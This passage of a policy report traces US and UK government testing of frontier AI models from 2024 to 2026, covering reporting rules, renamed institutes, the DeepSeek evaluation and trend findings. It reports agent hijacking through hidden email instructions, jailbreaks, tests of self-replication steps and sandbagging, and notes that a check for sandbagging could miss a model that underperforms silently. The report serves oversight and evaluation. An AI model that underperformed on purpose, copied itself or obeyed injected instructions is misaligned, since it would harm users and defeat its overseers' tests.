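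Numerical thresholds go out of date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, gave an example in *Recommendations*, part of its report on models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. The example is stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against computing thresholds, because the two models took similar amounts of computing power to train. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations.

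Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and no final version is known. If the rule was never finalized, the quarterly reports never began.

### Whether any model reached the threshold

In September 2024 BIS wrote that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, although BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers.

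The public figures are consistent with BIS's account. Meta disclosed that it had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish figures for their best models, so a model on sale in 2024 could have exceeded the threshold without outsiders knowing.

At least one training run probably crossed the order's 10²⁶ reporting threshold before the order ended. In early January 2025 Elon Musk said that his company xAI had finished the main stage of training Grok 3, with ten times the computing power of Grok 2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, later estimated Grok 3's total to be well above 10²⁶. xAI released the model in February, about four weeks after the order ended, and it is not public whether the company had reported the run to Commerce.

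The duty to report planned training could have given officials useful warning of runs like Grok 3's, but the duty to report red-team results applied only to finished models. On the public evidence, that second duty may never have applied to any model on the market. The detailed government test results from 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, came from voluntary agreements instead.

### What NIST told developers

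The order had also called for NIST guidance on red-teaming. In July 2024 NIST published the final version of its voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), and US AISI published a first draft of AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on misuse.

AI 600-1 adapts NIST's existing advice on managing AI risks to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, including help with weapons, invented facts, bias and privacy breaches, and suggests about 200 actions to reduce them. It describes red-teaming by members of the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working with AI systems. NIST advised developers to choose testers who had varied backgrounds and knew the setting in which people would use the system, and to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. AI 600-1 set no minimum number of testing hours or passing score,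 so it did little to resolve the vagueness that critics had found in the order.

AI 800-1 is narrower. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the institute left out bias and invented facts and concentrated on deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyber attacks and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. It recommended that developers start before they build a model. For the hospital-hacking model, the early steps might look like this:

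1. Write a threat profile that names an attacker, a task and the ability he would need from the model, such as a small criminal gang that wants to break into a hospital network and needs help finding software flaws.
2. Estimate how much harm the gang could do, and how much the model would add to the tools it already has.
3. Predict the model's hacking ability from tests of similar existing models, and plan extra tests during training if the prediction is uncertain.
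4. Decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable, weighing it against the model's benefits.
5. Plan the security and safeguards needed to stay below that level, and be ready to change the release if they are not finished in time.

The developer then measures the risk and makes sure it is controlled before release. The institute also suggested a form of red-teaming in which outside experts experiment freely with a model to find kinds of misuse that the threat profiles had missed. It acknowledged the limits of such tests, including that a realistic one can itself be dangerous or unethical. A high score on a cheap benchmark may also overstate the danger, since an attack can depend on equipment or materials that a model cannot supply.

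More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the draft. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued in its comments that methods for measuring misuse were still weak. The association wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, asked in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for later guidance on accidents and on models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

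US AISI released a second draft on 15 January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk, which partly addressed the trade group's complaint, and two more appendices, one on cyber attacks and one on chemical and biological misuse. It put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can do without it. It also adapted the advice to suit developers who publish their models' weights, and added advice for other companies in the supply chain. The AI Alliance, an industry group, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The draft still covered only misuse, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not get the wider guidance it wanted.

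AI 800-1 was still a draft when Biden's order ended, so the order's interim rule on reporting red-team results may have applied throughout. AI 600-1 arguably replaced that rule in July 2024, but its advice would have been too general for a report on a particular model.

### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* clarified US AISI's role by making it the government's "primary" point of contact with private developers for voluntary tests before and after release. Without such a contact, a company about to launch a model might have had to deal with several agencies, each with its own questions and security rules.

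Biden divided the testing by subject and by secrecy. US AISI would lead the unclassified tests, except those on nuclear risk, and other agencies would run classified ones:

| Who | What to test | What Biden asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour, and the ability to build other models with these skills | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
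| National Security Agency | Offensive cyber threats, in classified tests | Develop the ability to test models quickly | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly its nuclear security agency | Nuclear and radiological risks | Develop the ability to test models quickly | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | The same nuclear and radiological risks | Complete first tests of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
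| Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and US AISI | Chemical and biological threats, in classified tests | Write a joint plan for future tests | 22 May 2025 |

The split makes sense because a tester must know how a nuclear device works to judge whether a model has described a working one, and US law restricts that information. For chemical and biological tests, the agencies also had to make sure nobody could mistake their experiments for a weapons programme. All agencies had to share their results with US AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

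Before a model's release, US AISI had to send its findings and any suggested fixes to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. It also had to report to the president at least once a year. Biden did not require it to publish anything and gave it no power to delay a launch. The target of two models depended on "private sector cooperation", and the institute was already close to it. US AISI had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before the memorandum, and it published its results on o1 in December. Neither report covered chemical weapons or harmful autonomous behaviour, so the institute still had to widen its range of tests.

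In November US AISI set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate this work. US AISI chaired the taskforce, which brought together staff from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, including the National Security Agency.

### The revocation

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order if he won the 2024 election. After his victory, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, thought it was unclear whether he would repeal all of it or only part. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders.

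That order condemned Biden's policies in general terms and gave no specific reason for ending the AI reports. Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, arguing that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation and that developers should build systems free from ideological bias. The accompanying White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements for AI companies unnecessarily burdensome.

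Trump's complaint about burden is weak when applied to the reporting duties. BIS had estimated that its proposed rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report. Even if the work had taken several times as long, companies that could afford such training runs could have managed it. But Trump was complaining about the whole of Biden's order, which also dealt with civil rights, employment, consumer protection and much else.

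Developers' continuing duty to report under section 4.2 ended at once, as did Biden's instruction to Commerce to enforce it. The practical effect seems to have been small, because the known reporting consisted of one survey and the quarterly system had probably never started. The new administration could still have had BIS send AI companies another survey using the same power. Congress had not changed section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and BIS's authority to run surveys came through an older order, from 2012.

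A computing threshold also survived for a while in export policy. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the rule used the same kind of threshold as the revoked order. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule too.

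US AISI stayed open because Commerce had created it and Biden's order did not mention it. It also kept its voluntary August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's documents remained available, and on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, NIST updated its page on AI 800-1, which still invited comments until 15 March. But all of this work was at risk, because in Executive Order 14179 Trump had told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy.

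Biden's memorandum of October 2024 also stayed in force at first, although Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. All of the October memorandum's deadlines for testing fell after 20 January 2025, which left Trump's officials to decide how much of the programme to carry out.

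## 2025: new names and new priorities

US AISI continued to operate after Biden's order ended, but its future was uncertain. *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, from Investing News Network, cites a Reuters report that nobody from the institute attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Britain took part but declined to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Within four months of the summit, both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

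### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

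Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change", which was true of most of its tests. AISI had been testing models on weapons, hacking, autonomy and safeguards since 2023, and its societal impacts team was studying criminal misuse by October 2024. The clearest loss was work like the early experiment in which a model gave different career advice to rich and poor teenagers.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He named work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. As he described them, neither involves testing unreleased models, so the change left a gap in testing for bias before release.

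Kyle wrote in his letter that ministers could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to people misusing them, though a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded this subject. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that AISI's published work had covered only American systems until that year.

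Critics saw the new name as a sign of a wider change in policy. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* connected it with the refusal to sign in Paris, and took both as hints that Britain would pursue growth through lightly regulated innovation. But the renaming removed no regulatory powers, because AISI had none, and ministers had separately promised to consult on binding rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw AISI's partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards military and security uses of frontier models. Kyle's letter describes the partnership as assessing what models can do in dual-use science. Such testing doesn't by itself show a plan to use the models in defence.

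The agreement with Anthropic announced in the same press release was a stronger reason for concern. The government and the company would explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy grow, and the government said it would seek similar agreements with other companies. Kyle's department was now asking for commercial help from a company whose models it tested. There is no sign that this softened any test result, but it gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

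### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of US AISI, which had tested models only by agreement and could not regulate anyone. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the wording somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised that CAISI would hold AI systems to national security standards.

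CAISI would still be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests and help write voluntary guidelines. Its stated priorities narrowed slightly. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had asked for tests of cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful autonomous behaviour. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording still allows tests of autonomous behaviour, but the word "demonstrable" could discourage work on dangers nobody has yet observed. Lutnick also left out the memorandum's explicit reference to testing before release.

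The main additions concern other countries:

- CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- It would search adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can set off.
- It would represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

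The last task creates a conflict of interest in testing, because a body that promotes American AI abroad has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, even if its scientists do careful work.

Carvao later described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published the more relaxed view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. There is evidence for both readings. CAISI kept testing OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, but its most prominent publications were now about China. In 2026 the government renamed it again, to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same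 six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. President Trump called the company's app a "wake-up call", and his AI Action Plan that summer instructed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September.

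It could have published some of them much earlier. The former official in Just Security recalled that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. If so, CAISI's political superiors controlled when the public learned the results.

Another difference from the tests of Claude and o1 was that the models were already public. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. CAISI therefore needed no permission and had no launch date to meet. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it whatever CAISI found.

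NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

#### Capability and cost

That December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from another Chinese company, reported the percentage of tasks solved by most of the same models. Of the models below, gpt-oss and the two DeepSeek models have downloadable weights.

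| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
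| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

Lutnick summed up the findings as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for hacking, where the best American model led V3.1 by at least 30 points on both tests, but misleading for the rest of the table. V3.1 almost matched GPT-5 on general knowledge and beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the American model that users could also download, on every test except the two on hacking.

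CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs more of them. Ticong explains that CAISI counted the cost of the whole task, including retries and tool use.

This advantage did not last. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found the new DeepSeek model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. This published finding is also some evidence that CAISI does not report only what suits American companies.

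#### Hijacking and jailbreaks

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A user might ask an agent to summarise her emails, and one of them might contain an instruction to send her passwords to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The older R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

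Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American reference models answered 8%.

The hijacking result matters more to honest users, because a company that builds an assistant on DeepSeek's weights inherits the weakness and its customers may be harmed. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, so the jailbreak result is less useful for judging what determined criminals could do. Even a much stricter DeepSeek model would not have stopped them for long.

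Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had mistaken a general weakness of open models for a Chinese one. He was wrong to say that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss was among the seven models tested. But one American open model is little evidence for deciding whether the weakness came from open weights or Chinese origin. Later evidence suggests that neither necessarily makes a model vulnerable. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST reported that publicly available attacks never hijacked it.

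#### Political content

According to the technology site iHLS, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such claims as the American ones, but the underlying rates were fairly low. Ticong gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

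Two independent projects found a similar pattern using other methods. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. It measured how much less willing each model was to help with these than with harmless political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash's willingness fell from 96% to 18%, the largest drop, while ten models dropped by less than 10 points.

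*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1 diverged clearly from the other models, most of them Western, but a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not, so models with the same name can answer differently. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that the slant was in the weights. Amazon's version may have had different settings or extra instructions.

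Hartford objected that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. This is a good objection to any claim that American models are politically neutral, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding about DeepSeek, because faults in American models would not make DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen accurate.

#### The framing and the private tests

Hartford objected mainly to the phrase "adversary AI" and the talk of national security. A company that uses DeepSeek's app sends its data to China, but one that runs the weights on its own computers does not. He accused NIST of blurring the two and pointed out it had found no backdoors or spyware. CAISI tested only the weights, so its results are poor evidence about data going to China. They do support a warning about assistants that strangers can hijack, which is a security problem wherever the model runs.

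Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are relevant to such a ban, but the capability scores are not, since a model that is slightly worse at mathematics can still be perfectly safe to use.

Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. That is a real drawback, but a developer can train on public questions or report only the tests on which its model does well. In the 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, for example, the model was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old, on the benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tasks.

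CAISI combined results from many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Every 200 points on CAISI's published scale triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

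The eight-month lag depends on how CAISI weighted the five fields, which it counted equally. V4 Pro was close to the best models in mathematics but solved only an estimated 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The separate scores are more useful to an official worried about cyber attacks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

CAISI and AISI also continued the joint work on safeguards they began with Claude in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of it in September 2025. OpenAI published its account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, on 12 September.

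The work had spread from models to products. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI had started red-teaming OpenAI's agents, including ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. This partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that tests of a model reveal little about the products built on it. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, reports that the testers found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and that OpenAI fixed problems quickly.

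NIST wrote that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from the two institutes' research. The AI Security Institute said the work was meant to inform governments about risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The arrangement was voluntary. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the lawyer Whittaker noted that developers had given the testers deep access to their systems.

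These accounts are much better evidence that testing influenced the companies than anything from 2024, when neither joint report recorded a fix. But the companies chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking responsive. The repairs they disclosed do not show which findings they did not act on, or whether any finding delayed a launch. The same testers could show how well the repairs worked by repeating their attacks on the repaired systems and publishing the success rates before and after.

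### The international network and the NIST consortium

Britain and the United States also belong to a wider group, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members share evaluation methods, and some have tested models together. The first joint exercise was mainly a trial of the methods. American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages.

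Joint exercises matter because two institutes can give the same model different scores. In 2024 the British and American tests differed on whether o1 was better at hacking than its rivals, although they used different tasks. CAISI's later work shows that results can differ even on the same tasks. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which NIST attributed to differences in prompts, scaffolds and the amount of text a model may process. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result for V4 Pro. Agreement is probably easier on plain questions than on agent tasks, where scores depend heavily on the testers' software. The settings are therefore almost as important as the score for a government that wants to rely on an ally's tests.

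The network, too, dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It then published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluation, which NIST announced. Its two most active members, CAISI and AISI, also began to work together faster. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and according to Just Security they published the results within days.

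In 2026 NIST also changed the name and scope of its AI Safety Consortium, which became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST had set it up in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could advise on measuring AI safety. Membership had grown from about 200 to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found almost no public record of what the members had done. NIST asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes and invited organisations with relevant technical skills to join on a first-come, first-served basis. One of the consortium's six new task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, a subject missing from CAISI's list of tasks.

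## December 2025 to July 2026: what the UK tests measured

Until late 2025, AISI published results from individual rounds of testing, such as those for five colour-coded models in May 2024 and those in the joint reports on Claude and o1. On 18 December 2025 it published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first overview of two years of testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a summary meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". In 2026 AISI published much more detailed results on cyber attacks.

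### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier models by then. The results concern models released between 2022 and October 2025 and cover chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society. Testers usually ran each task ten times on each model.

AISI did not name any model or company. Its charts mostly show the best result achieved by each date, so readers can see how fast the leading models improved. AISI had access to some models before their release and to others only afterwards, but without names, outsiders can't tell which were which.

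#### Chemistry and biology

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In 2022 models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts in relative terms, or roughly 23% of the available marks. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61% of the marks.

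AISI also tested more practical skills. It asked models to write protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and scored them from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44% in biology.

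The most direct evidence about misuse comes from an uplift study. AISI had people without a scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the model group.

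Carrying out a feasible protocol still takes practical skill and the right equipment. AISI reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped them succeed, because keener participants may have both asked it more questions and worked more carefully. The models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but struggled to design one from start to finish.

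#### Self-replication and deliberate underperformance

In 2023, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself to new servers. AISI now tests the separate skills this would take, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these 20 tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

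The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and a model would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. The best models did well at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at the later ones, such as keeping a copy running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

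AISI also checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. Some models could do this when testers told them to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model that reasoned about underperforming unprompted, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models had written, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without mentioning it.

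#### Safeguards

AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one leading system. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new attack.

This roughly 40-fold difference is good evidence that a company can make misuse harder by investing in safeguards. The comparison covers only two systems, and only requests about biological weapons, which companies guard against most heavily, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. Simple attacks worked on other recent systems, and the same system was often much easier to attack on other subjects. An attacker might therefore need far less than seven hours to get past the hospital-hacking model's refusals, even if its developer had excellent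 protections against biological misuse.

AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 means capability perfectly predicts resistance). So governments can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable. The hours experts need to break a model's safeguards may become a less useful measure of their strength, since AISI announced in February 2026 an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

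#### How far the figures can be trusted

AISI warned that it was probably underestimating what models could do. It often had no permission to fine-tune them, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build a task-specific scaffold. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold for a leading model raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

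Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, since a model that does well on a tidy exercise may be less useful in practice. In the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers stressed that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use.

### The persuasion studies

The Trends Report also covers persuasion, which AISI measures by asking people their opinions on political issues before and after they talk to a model. Larger models changed opinions more, and extra training in persuasion had a bigger effect than size. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But in a separate experiment, people who used a chatbot to research political questions learned about as much as people who searched the internet.

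Those studies did not show whether models were more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

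The models seem to have won by writing more, with 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and speeds, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The model was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

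When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions or any effect on donations. Participants had agreed to paid conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would agree to talk to a campaign for that long. The experiments did not test what happens when people talk to persuasive models repeatedly, though the results are a good reason to worry about it.

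### How AISI measures the length of a cyber task

By late 2025 one model had completed some of AISI's cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience. To compare models of very different ability on one scale, AISI also estimates a "time horizon": how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes unreliable at it. It explained the method in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

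1. AISI takes a set of self-contained hacking exercises and estimates how long each would take a cyber expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the exercises with a simple scaffold. It may read and write at most 2.5 million tokens on each one.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

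The approach comes from METR, and its last step is to fit a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and k sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 60 minutes for the hospital-hacking model and k were 1, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, because 1 / (1 + 15/60) = 0.8. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, and more relevant to an attacker who needs dependable results.

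AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the model would succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes. This doesn't mean that it could replace an expert for 16 minutes, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

### From eight months to 4.7

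In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models first appeared. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the later one.

The starting date may explain part of the change, because the trend in the December report went back to early 2023 and so included a slower period. The newer estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Two sets of tasks from different organisations therefore give similar doubling times, although both estimates use METR's method and could share its faults.

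AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported in May that both had substantially exceeded the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. It said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

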